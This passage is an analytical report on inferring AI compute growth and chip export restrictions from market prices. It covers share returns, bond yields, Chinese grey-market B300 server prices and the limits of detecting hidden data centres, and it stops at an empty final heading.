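The Bank of Canada working paper *High-Frequency Cross-Sectional Identification of Military News Shocks* (Amodeo and Briganti, 2025) estimates how much investors revise their expectations of defence spending after major news. It bases the estimate on the pattern of share returns across American military contractors.

Let λ be the proportion of a company's sales that comes from military contracts. If investors expect military spending to rise by a proportion γ, and the company's other sales stay the same, its total sales should rise by λγ. If its profit margin also stays the same and the change is permanent, its share price should rise by the same percentage. Allowing for other news gives the regression:

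return_i = α + γλ_i + ε_i

Here α captures anything that affects all the companies equally, such as a change in corporate tax, and ε_i captures news about company i alone. For example, Lockheed Martin gets about 71% of its sales from military contracts and Boeing about 30%. If investors expect 10% more military spending, Lockheed's shares should rise by 7.1% and Boeing's by 3%, apart from other news. Dividing the 4.1-point difference in returns by the 0.41 difference in λ recovers the 10%.

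Amodeo and Briganti apply this to 12 events between 2001 and 2022, using each contractor's weekly abnormal return. For the automatic budget cuts of 2013, the slope across 21 contractors was −0.066, meaning investors expected military spending to fall by 6.6%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the slope implied that they expected a 27.3% increase. All 12 slopes had the expected sign, and nine were significant at the 10% level.

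The choice of dates may make the results look stronger than they are. The 2013 cuts took effect on 1 March, but Amodeo and Briganti measured returns in the week ending 31 January, when defence shares reached their low. They reason that the market had already reacted to official warnings. But picking the week of the largest fall tends to exaggerate the slope, and an ordinary significance test does not correct for that choice.

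An analyst could adapt the method to compute by replacing military sales with data-centre sales. The companies and returns in this example are invented.

| Invented company | Data-centre share of sales (λ) | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 90% | −10% |
| Memory maker | 70% | −7% |
| Server maker | 50% | −8% |
| Network supplier | 30% | −3% |
| Industrial group | 10% | −2% |

The best-fit line through these points has a slope of −0.10 and an intercept of −1%. Investors therefore seem to expect 10% less data-centre revenue, while some other news lowered all five shares by 1%. With only five companies, the 95% confidence interval for the change in expected revenue runs from about −17% to −3%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

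Nvidia's share price alone gives a rough estimate of R1's effect on forecasts of data-centre revenue. Data centres brought in nearly 90% of Nvidia's revenue at the time. If a company with no data-centre revenue would have fallen 1.5%, as the S&P 500 did, Nvidia's additional fall of 15.5 percentage points implies that investors cut their forecast of its data-centre revenue by about 17%. We can't estimate the error from one company, and all the doubts about the January returns apply here too.

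The method fails for power producers if the analyst uses only their share of sales to data centres. If data centres bought a tenth of Vistra's electricity, a 28% fall in its shares would imply that investors expected those sales to fall by 280%, which is impossible. The calculation leaves out the effect on Vistra's other sales, although data centres can raise the price of all the electricity it sells. Amodeo and Briganti's more general formula multiplies λ by a measure of how strongly each company's affected sales respond to the news. For a power producer, the analyst would have to estimate that measure from a model of the electricity market.

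Even among chip companies, changes in margins and interest rates can be mistaken for changes in demand for compute. The slope measures expected profit, so it can be negative because investors expect lower chip prices, even if they expect no fall in the number of chips sold. The intercept removes the effect of a change in interest rates only if the change affects all the shares equally. Companies that depend heavily on AI often have more of their value in distant profits, so higher rates lower their share prices more, which would look like weaker demand for compute in the regression.

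### Bond yields around AI model releases

Even a repeated price movement can have contradictory explanations. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the yearly returns from holding the bonds until they mature, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

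Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with movements around randomly chosen dates in the same years. The falls were significant at the 5% level in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, after correcting for the number of bonds tested, but not in a window of 30 days on either side. They came mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

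In a standard economic model, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so good news about growth should raise yields. Falling yields would then mean that investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. Taken literally, the model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large.

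Other explanations for the fall in yields are compatible with faster growth. If the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save more of their income, those households may buy more bonds and push yields down. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. The fall in yields alone therefore cannot show whether investors expect AI to slow growth or speed it up.

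Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 showed no clear systematic movement around the same releases. A fall in yields can raise share prices without a change in expected compute demand. In the earlier example with r at 10% and g at 5%, reducing r by 0.1 percentage points raises the price by 2%. Nvidia's shares often move more than that in a day, so ordinary noise could easily hide the effect.

The bond result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open-weight ones, and the net change across all 47 was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that made Metaculus users expect general AI sooner and those that made them expect it later,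 although that distinction mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

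## Price gaps between China and other markets

Unless something stops them, traders buy a product where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive until the two prices differ only by taxes and transport costs. Economists call this the law of one price. AI server prices should follow it closely, because flying a server across the world costs little compared with its price. If the same server costs twice as much in Shenzhen as in California, something is blocking the trade or making it expensive.

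### What the gap contains

An analyst can split the Chinese price of a restricted server into five parts:

P_C = P_F + t P_F + T + L + S

P_F is the price abroad, t is the tax rate and T is the cost of transport. L compensates sellers for legal risk. S is a scarcity premium, which buyers pay when sellers cannot bring in enough servers to meet demand.

Goods entering mainland China from Hong Kong normally carry 13% value-added tax, according to *倒卖B300*, an investigation of the server trade by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. The tax on a $400,000 server is $52,000, and transport probably adds a few thousand dollars.

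Legal risk can cost far more. If sellers lose a proportion q of their servers to seizure, each server that arrives must sell for 1 / (1 − q) times its cost for them to break even. Losing 10% requires a markup of 11%, and losing 30% requires one of 43%. Sellers will also want compensation for the risk of prison, which is harder to estimate.

Tighter enforcement raises L, but S also depends on Chinese demand. Stronger demand would leave the gap unchanged if sellers could supply any number of servers at a constant cost, because more servers would come in. If the number of servers is fixed, stronger demand widens the gap without any change in enforcement. An analyst who treats every widening as a sign of tighter enforcement therefore assumes that supply is very elastic.

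### What a second market removes

When global demand for AI servers grows or memory becomes more expensive, the price of a server rises both in China and abroad. If a worldwide boom raises both prices by 20%, the ratio between them does not change. This is the comparison-good method again, with the advantage that the comparison good is the same machine.

The ratio still includes anything that affects prices in only one market, such as a boom among Chinese AI companies. It can also change even if the barriers stay the same. For example, a server that costs $400,000 abroad and $550,000 in China has a price gap of 38%. If the foreign price rises to $480,000 and sellers still add $150,000, the gap shrinks to 31%. The gap in dollars is therefore worth checking as well as the percentage.

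### Nvidia's B300 server

The B300 server contains eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, and the United States bans its sale to China. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* summarises Financial Times interviews with Chinese traders, who said the server's price rose from 4 million yuan (about $550,000) to more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in the first half of 2026. The server typically sold for about $400,000 in the United States, so the Chinese price rose from 38% above the US price to 175% above it.

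Tax explains little of this gap. Excluding the $52,000 in tax, it grew from $98,000 to $648,000. If the risk of seizure were the only other cost, sellers would have had to lose 18% of their servers at the start and 59% by the middle of the year. The second figure seems too high for a trade that was still attracting sellers, so buyers were probably paying a large scarcity premium.

The calculation assumes that the American price stayed at $400,000. But the Reuters report *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 30 April 2026) put it at around $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 by April. With those prices, the gap grows from 10% to 100%. The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain, but its growth is less so. Relative to the American price, the Chinese price doubled if the American price was constant, and rose by a factor of 1.8 if the American price increased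 as Reuters reported.

Exchange rates add some uncertainty. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, converts the same 4 million yuan to $589,000, which would make the initial gap 47% instead of 38%.

The two American prices may describe different configurations. Caijing saw a purchase contract for a "3T" version, which probably means three terabytes of ordinary memory. At the September price of $3.00 per gigabit for DDR5 chips, that much memory would cost about $74,000, several times as much as a year earlier. Memory could therefore explain much of the $50,000 rise in the American price. It could also create a false gap between the two markets if an analyst compares a Chinese server with an American one that has less memory.

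Prices rose even faster in the second half of the year. Caijing's sources said the spot price in Shenzhen was over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on 10 October. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price had reached $2.8 million by 9 November. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it rose to $3.4 million later that month, five to six times the American price.

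| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.59 million) | $500,000 | 17% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 86% |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.17 million) | $550,000 | 113% |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.53 million) | $550,000 | about 360% |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | about 410% |
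| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | $570,000–$680,000 | 400–500% |

The table uses the Reuters exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar up to mid-2026 and 6.71 for October. The American price after April is an assumption, although Caijing also gives $550,000 as the factory price. The last American price is calculated from Ferreira's multiple. If the American price had already risen by October, the table overstates the gaps for October and early November.

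The fall in NAND prices left open whether Chinese companies were short of GPUs or had lost interest in them. But grey-market servers became much more expensive in the same months, which points to a shortage.

### A100 servers and the RTX 6000 Pro

Older and smaller products became more expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites Financial Times figures that servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in mid-2026. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan in January to as much as 130,000.

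These are price rises in one market rather than gaps between markets, so worldwide causes could explain part of them. Old chips also gained value elsewhere, though H100 rents rose only 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, far less than a tripling. Higher memory prices may have contributed to the RTX 6000 Pro's rise. At September's DDR5 price per gigabit, the card's 96 gigabytes of memory would cost about $2,300, while the card's price rose by about $11,700.

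The A100 helps separate the effect of legal risk on prices from that of scarcity. The United States has banned its export to China since 2022, so many of the A100 servers on sale there have probably been in the country for years. Their resellers do not have to smuggle them in, so they need little compensation for legal risk. The tripled price should therefore be mostly a scarcity premium, paid by buyers who could not get or afford anything newer.

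### Rents inside China

Renting a GPU used to be cheaper in China than in the United States, but by mid-2026 a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rates matched or exceeded American ones. Tom's Hardware attributes the earlier discount to plentiful smuggled chips. The change makes the server prices more believable, because speculation among brokers would not by itself raise rents. A broker can advertise a server at any price, but a company that rents one by the month is presumably using it.

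Rents rose much less than server prices, though. Pan and colleagues reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract in April. If that was for a B300 server with eight GPUs, it comes to about $4.76 per GPU-hour. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reported that an index from the startup Liquid Compute had put the B300 at $4.55 and rising in November 2025. Chinese companies would then have been paying about the going rate to rent a server, even though it cost 86% more to buy.

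The likely reason is that Chinese companies could rent the same GPUs abroad, an alternative that hardware buyers didn't have. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. A provider in China that charged far more than one in Malaysia would lose customers, except those that had to keep their data in China.

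Rented out at 190,000 yuan a month, a server bought for 7 million yuan takes 37 months to earn back its price, before electricity costs. At the same rent, one bought for $550,000 takes 20 months. Buyers in China who accepted the longer wait may have expected rents to rise, valued a machine that no foreign government could cut off, or planned to resell it. The server price therefore depends partly on expectations about future restrictions, while the rent depends mostly on how scarce compute is now.

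### Enforcement, Chinese demand and Beijing's import limits

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route Nvidia servers to China. Authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. Industry sources told Pan and colleagues that prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. This timing is the best evidence that enforcement widened the price gap.

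Chinese demand also jumped in the same weeks. According to a Morgan Stanley note that Pan and colleagues cite, Chinese models' share of worldwide token use rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that token use in February and March reached as much as six or seven times the December level. Comparing China with the United States does not control for this jump in demand, because it was specific to China.

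Demand could even explain the whole change. Between late 2025 and April, the Chinese price rose 75% and the American price rose 10%, so the ratio of the Chinese price to the American one rose 59%. With the elasticities from the earlier examples (0.5 for demand and 0.1 for supply), a rise that large would require either a 32% increase in Chinese demand relative to demand elsewhere or a 24% cut in supply. A 32% increase is easy to believe given that token use had multiplied, even if other chips handled much of the extra work.

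A count of servers entering China would show whether demand or enforcement drove the price rise, since stronger demand should increase the number and stricter enforcement should reduce it. The traders said that supply had run out, which points to enforcement, but they gave no numbers. Enforcement probably contributed to the rise in the spring of 2026, though the price alone cannot show whether it caused most of it or only a small part.

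Beijing was also keeping chips out of China. Pan and colleagues' sources said that uncertainty over the H200, which Washington had allowed to be sold there, was adding to the price of the B300. Buyers who cannot import the H200 may bid for the banned B300 instead.

### The H200

President Trump cleared the sale of H200s to China in December 2025, but the price gap widened for most of the following year. If American policy were the only barrier, the gap should have narrowed once deliveries began, or even earlier in anticipation.

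Hardly any chips arrived at first. In mid-January, according to the technology site AlgeriaTech, Chinese authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted, but did not publish a ban. They also pressed companies to buy domestic chips. On 24 February an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had American licences, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that Nvidia had still shipped nothing. A few chips had arrived by 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

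Larger deliveries began in the summer. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips and had American permission for up to 100,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AlgeriaTech notes that other reports give a lower limit. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would equal about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Nvidia stopped these shipments in November, and its forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

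The B300's price rose fastest in roughly the same months as the largest H200 deliveries. One possible reason the deliveries didn't stop the rise is that Beijing wanted companies to keep the H200s outside the mainland, and told them they could send the chips to Hong Kong. Another is that 80,000 older chips may be few compared with what Chinese companies wanted.

Prices in Hong Kong can help separate the effects of American and Chinese restrictions, because American chip controls cover Hong Kong as they do the mainland, but it has its own customs border. If an H200 cost much more in Hong Kong than in the United States, the difference would mainly reflect American restrictions. If the Shenzhen price exceeded the Hong Kong price by more than the 13% tax, the excess would mainly reflect Chinese restrictions. The comparison must also allow for the costs of a legal sale. AlgeriaTech reports that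 the United States put a 25% tariff on these chips in January and requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before export. If the tariff applies to an H200 passing through the United States, the tariff and the Chinese tax together would raise its price by about 41%, even without scarcity.

### Opposite movements in November 2026

When GPU prices move in opposite directions in different markets, that is good evidence of a restriction, as opposite movements are in share prices. For example, the remote-access rule of 19 November should have lowered GPU prices in the foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies and raised them inside China.

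That is roughly what happened. Liquid Compute's index of B300 rents fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers began to offer thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Between 9 November and the last week of the month, the price of a server in China rose from $2.8 million to as much as $3.4 million, an increase of up to 21%. The price had risen about 10% in the month before, so the existing trend would account for roughly 5 of the 21 percentage points.

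The fall in rents is weaker evidence than it looks. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that rents were already falling in October, before the government announced the rule. Nvidia's own restrictions may have contributed, since Downing reported on 9 November that the company was imposing a "51% non-Chinese quota" on partners that rent out its GPUs. There was also no general glut, since new orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

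The resale offers fit the rule better. One seller told the marketplace GPU Mart that it was selling because of the rule, and owners would otherwise have little apparent reason to suddenly sell thousands of scarce GPUs. But GPU Mart and Liquid Compute both earn money from trading compute, so they gain from publicity about a sudden increase in supply.

Rents inside China should now be more informative than they were in the spring. If Chinese companies can no longer rent freely abroad, foreign rents will do less to hold down domestic ones, and a gap could open between the two, as it did for hardware prices.

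### Traders' quotes and procurement records

Nearly all these Chinese prices are asking prices, not prices paid. Caijing followed a broker who spent about two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a deal. He went to a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposed to be staying and found 40 or 50 people, all brokers. One seller who had a server would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. In a market like this, several brokers may advertise the same server, and one buyer's enquiry may reach a seller many times and look like a surge in demand.

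News reports also tend to give the top of the price range. For April, Caijing reported a range of 5.5 to 7 million yuan, and Reuters reported about 7 million. At 5.5 million, the gap would have been 46% instead of 86%.

Contracts are more reliable. Caijing saw a contract from 8 September that priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan including tax, for delivery in four to eight weeks. A server available immediately cost more than 15 million yuan that month. The seller presumably expected 10.3 million to cover all its costs and the legal risk, so spot buyers were paying more than 4.7 million yuan extra for immediate delivery.

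Part of that difference may instead cover the risk that the server never arrives. 10.3 million yuan is about 31% less than the spot price of 15 million, which is the discount a buyer who pays in advance should get for a 31% chance of losing the whole payment. The contract promised refunds and penalties, but Caijing points out that courts may not protect a deal in restricted goods. Sellers can also gain by breaking the contract. If a seller agrees on 7 million yuan and the spot price reaches 13 million before delivery, the seller makes 3.9 million more by paying a 30% penalty and selling to someone else.

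Procurement records show what buyers have agreed to pay. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes, which could not legally import them without an American licence. The chips cost 11.94 million yuan in total, an average of about 213,000 yuan ($30,000) each. By comparison, a B300 server at 4 million yuan costs 500,000 yuan per GPU. The lower average in the contracts is plausible for a mixture of older and newer chips.

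The records cannot confirm the 2026 price rise because they end on 15 January, before most of it, and the examples C4ADS lists include A100s but no B300s. Many of the purchases are also part of large orders that include other equipment, so an analyst cannot always tell what one chip cost. Universities may also pay different prices from ByteDance. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* reports that Chinese authorities were considering exemptions for academic research, which could give universities easier access to some chips. The most useful check would be a monthly series of contracts for the same server from one kind of buyer.

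### Gallium and germanium

China's export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment, produced a gap in the other direction, with higher prices outside China. On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences from 1 August. It produces nearly all of the world's new gallium and more than half of its germanium, so buyers elsewhere had few alternatives. In December 2024 China banned sales of both metals to the United States, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year.

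A kilogram of germanium cost roughly $1,300 in both China and Europe before China's export controls. By September 2025 it cost nearly $5,000 in Europe and roughly $2,000 in China. Gallium prices also diverged, and in the spring of 2025 the Chinese price was only about a third of the European one. Trade barriers make a good cheaper than elsewhere in a country that produces it, but more expensive in a country that has to buy it from abroad, as with AI chips in China.

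Germanium's price nearly quadrupled in Europe after the controls, but it also rose by about half in China, so some of the increase probably had causes common to both markets. Dividing the European rise by the Chinese one leaves a factor of about 2.5. This still overstates how much the controls raised the price for foreign buyers, because metal that could not leave China held down the Chinese price and so widened the gap. The gap in B300 server prices after November 2026 will likewise overstate how much the restrictions raised Chinese prices if Chinese demand no longer supports prices abroad.

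The metals are much easier to study than servers. A kilogram of germanium of a given purity is the same product everywhere, and price agencies publish regular quotes for both markets. Only China was restricting the trade, so the barrier measured by the price gap was China's. Chinese customs also reports export quantities. It recorded no exports of either metal in unprocessed or lightly processed form in August 2023, the first month of licensing. That figure exaggerates the initial effect, because exporters were waiting for licences and foreign buyers had stocked up in July.

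## When price signals are reliable

Prices linked to AI are usually harder to interpret than the price of germanium. An analyst can trust a price more if AI makes up a large share of demand for the good, supply responds slowly, and the price can move freely and comes from real trades. It also helps if other possible causes would produce a different pattern and if someone records the quantities.

### Testing the conditions

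Prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a better signal of AI compute growth than copper prices, because AI makes up nearly all of the demand for HBM but too little of the demand for copper to have a noticeable effect on its price. Household electricity rates are also a poor signal. Watten and colleagues point out that Virginia had the most data-centre growth of any state but a roughly average change in residential prices, while California had the largest proportional price increase and little data-centre growth.

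Slow supply makes a change in demand easier to see in prices. In a high-demand scenario that Zhou and colleagues cite, the US Energy Information Administration projects that data centres could raise Texas wholesale prices by nearly 80% by 2027. In their own model for 2030, the grid can expand, and very different amounts of demand lead to similar prices. Real supply may stay slow for longer than that model assumes. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) argue in *AI for AI* that uncertain demand forecasts, construction risks and the fear that overbuilding would depress prices may discourage investment in power plants. But slow supply does not help an analyst identify the cause of a price change, because it magnifies the effect of a cold winter or a closed power plant just as much.

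Some prices hardly move. PJM's capacity price has been at its cap for three auctions, and TrendForce's figures show no change in HBM4 contract prices from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Friedrich Hayek observed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that when quoted prices become rigid, the other terms of the contract adjust instead. For AI goods, those terms include waiting times, which were 26 to 40 weeks for new B300s in November 2026. Waiting times and shortfalls are therefore worth recording alongside prices.

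Other prices move freely but are based on few trades. Futures on cryptocurrency exchanges that tracked the value of OpenAI, then unlisted, fell 5.0% around the release of Kimi K3. Taboga warns that low liquidity and the mix of traders on these exchanges may make their prices less informative. Shenzhen brokers' asking prices have a similar weakness.

Before looking at the data, an analyst should write down how each rival cause would affect several prices. A boom in Chinese AI should raise both server prices in China and GPU rents in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent capacity. A rule against renting abroad should also raise Chinese server prices but lower those rents. These two causes are much easier to tell apart than an American ban on selling chips and a Chinese ban on buying them.

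Quantities are available for electricity and, less precisely, for memory, but not for GPU rentals or smuggled servers.

None of the prices in the table meets every condition. "Growth" in the last column means estimating the compute build-out, and "restriction" means detecting a change in who can buy chips.

| Price | What it mainly measures | Delay | Main confounder | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
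| GPU rents | Scarcity of spare compute | Days to weeks | Ageing of the chip | Growth, together with a chip count |
| Server memory contracts | Server demand relative to memory supply | About a quarter | Stockpiling and producers' capacity choices | Growth |
| PJM capacity price | Forecast data-centre demand | Moves before construction | Speculative requests and rule changes | Growth in plans |
| Local wholesale electricity | Power use in one area | Minutes | Weather, fuel and line limits | Growth in one area |
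| Retail electricity | Utilities' average costs | Months to years | Fuel and fixed costs | Neither |
| Copper | Industrial demand and mine output | Days | Tariffs and construction | Neither |
| One company's shares | Expected profits | Minutes | Any other news about the company | Restriction, if the date is known |
| Chinese suppliers' shares minus American ones | Who gains and loses from a barrier | Minutes to days | Beijing's own restrictions | Restriction |
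| Server price gap with China | Trade barriers relative to Chinese demand | Weeks | A boom in Chinese AI | Restriction |

### Combining signals that share a cause

Suppose again that the prior odds are 1 to 19 that an unannounced tightening of chip export controls began this month. The price of a server in Shenzhen then jumps, GPU rents in China rise, and Cambricon's shares outperform the Chinese market. If each of these signals is three times as likely in a month when controls tighten as in other months, and the three are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 27. The posterior odds are then 27 to 19, a probability of 59%.

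But a wave of enthusiasm for Chinese AI could produce all three without any change in the controls. If the three always moved together, the second and third would add no evidence, and the posterior odds would be only 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

Most real cases lie in between. Let N be the number of signals and ρ the correlation between them in months when nothing happened. A simple discount is to multiply the ratios as if they were independent, then reduce the product:

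combined ratio = (product of the N ratios)^(1 / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

This is exact if the signals are normally distributed, equally precise and equally correlated. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gets the same results at the two extremes, where N independent experts count N times and N perfectly correlated experts count once.

| Correlation ρ | Combined ratio | Probability of a tightening |
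|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 3 | 14% |

Even a modest correlation between signals removes most of the benefit of combining them, and collecting more signals of the same kind does little to restore it. If signals each have a ratio of 3 and a correlation of 0.5, their combined ratio cannot exceed 9, however many are added. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. They expressed the loss as the number of independent experts that would be as informative as the whole group, a measure that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains. By this measure, three signals with a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 1.5 independent signals.

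AI-related prices are probably highly correlated. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that a few hyperscalers and leading AI developers account for much of the demand for AI chips. If one of them raises its spending plans, GPU rents, memory prices and chipmakers' share prices may all rise within weeks, and an analyst could mistake the effects of one decision for three independent pieces of evidence.

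The same formula shows why opposite movements are so useful. Suppose American suppliers' shares fall and their Chinese competitors' shares rise, each with a ratio of 3, and the two groups normally move together with a correlation of 0.5. Because a restriction should push them in opposite directions, ρ enters the formula as −0.5. The combined ratio is then 9², or 81, compared with 9 for two independent signals.

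An analyst who knows nothing about the correlation between sources may prefer a more cautious rule. Suppose controls either tightened or did not, and the analyst can either issue a warning or stay silent. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, proved that the strategy with the best guaranteed result in such cases uses the single best source and ignores the rest. If the analyst has a third option, such as opening an investigation, the best guaranteed strategy may need two sources, but never more. These strategies protect against the worst possible correlation, so they discard a lot of information when the analyst can estimate ρ from a few years of ordinary months.

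### The smallest hidden project that prices could reveal

A 1-gigawatt data centre would be hard to find from electricity prices, despite its size. It uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and typically costs about $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a data centre this size could hold roughly 770,000 of them.

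PJM (2026) reports that it bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity in its July 2026 auction, so 1 gigawatt is about 0.7% of the total. Routine changes are much larger. The credited capacity of gas plants alone rose by 5,639 megawatts from the previous auction, mainly because of higher ratings, conversions from coal, and plants that had not taken part the year before. At the price cap, an extra gigawatt of demand would not change the price, though it would add about 15% to the shortfall. The auction price also responds to forecast demand, which would not include a secret data centre at first.

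A rough threshold applies to any market. Let M be the size of the market, and let u be the standard deviation of the shifts in supply and demand that the analyst cannot explain, as a proportion of M. A hidden project of size m shifts demand by m/M. The elasticities magnify this shift and the unexplained ones equally, so they cancel out. For the project's effect to exceed two standard deviations of the unexplained movements:

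m > 2uM

If u is 1%, the smallest project the analyst can detect in PJM is about 2.8 gigawatts. To detect a one-gigawatt project, the analyst would have to reduce u to about 0.36%.

The threshold can be lower for local prices. In a zone that uses 10 gigawatts and whose lines to its neighbours are full, it is 0.6 gigawatts, even with a u of 3%. But one broken power plant also affects prices more in a small zone, and an analyst who watches dozens of zones will face the same problem of false alarms as one who scans share prices. Because a data centre runs all year, averaging over several months also lowers the threshold. Averaging 12 months of independent errors would lower the PJM threshold from 2.8 to 0.8 gigawatts, but the real improvement would be smaller because many unexplained changes last longer than a month.

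GPU prices are even less sensitive to a hidden project. If the analyst can predict the balance of supply and demand for AI chips only to within 10%, a project would have to absorb 20% of the market to be detectable. The world has roughly 20 million leading AI chips, so the project would need about 4 million of them. Those chips would need more than 5 gigawatts even if each drew only as much power as an H100.

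### Chip counts, satellites and power records

Direct measures can find much smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well such measures would work for enforcing an international agreement on AI. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s would need about 1.3 gigawatts, so even a cluster containing all the untraced chips would be smaller than the smallest one likely to show up in PJM's prices.

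Satellite images can identify data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that deliberate concealment could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

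Utility records reveal a data centre through its constant demand. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the United States has at least 137 of them, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A project could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts. A site with its own supply would not affect local electricity prices, but satellite images might still show its cooling equipment.

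Satellite images also help measure the build-out that companies do not hide. Epoch AI combines them with permits and company statements, identifies the cooling equipment and estimates how much computing power it could serve. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger when it misidentifies the equipment. For example, it first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It may also miss sites below 100 megawatts, and standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside.

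These uncertainties are large, but smaller than those of an estimate from prices, which also depends on elasticities that nobody has measured for AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on permits and company publications. Images can also show construction months before a data centre opens. Prices are more useful for judging whether the new capacity is enough to meet demand, which images can't show.

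Direct measures are much weaker for detecting restrictions. Images of a building rarely show who is using the chips inside, and Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements are often secret. Customs records leave out smuggled servers, while company accounts report sales in dollars and arrive weeks after the quarter ends. In 2026, the American government's count of approved exports was not public for six months. The grey-market price in Shenzhen may well be the earliest available evidence of a sudden loss of supply.

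A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes combining trade records, building permits, electricity data, job advertisements, satellite images and water use. Investors' moods affect share prices much more than they affect satellite images, so an analyst who already has one price signal will usually learn more from one of these records than from a second price.

### How much information a price can contain

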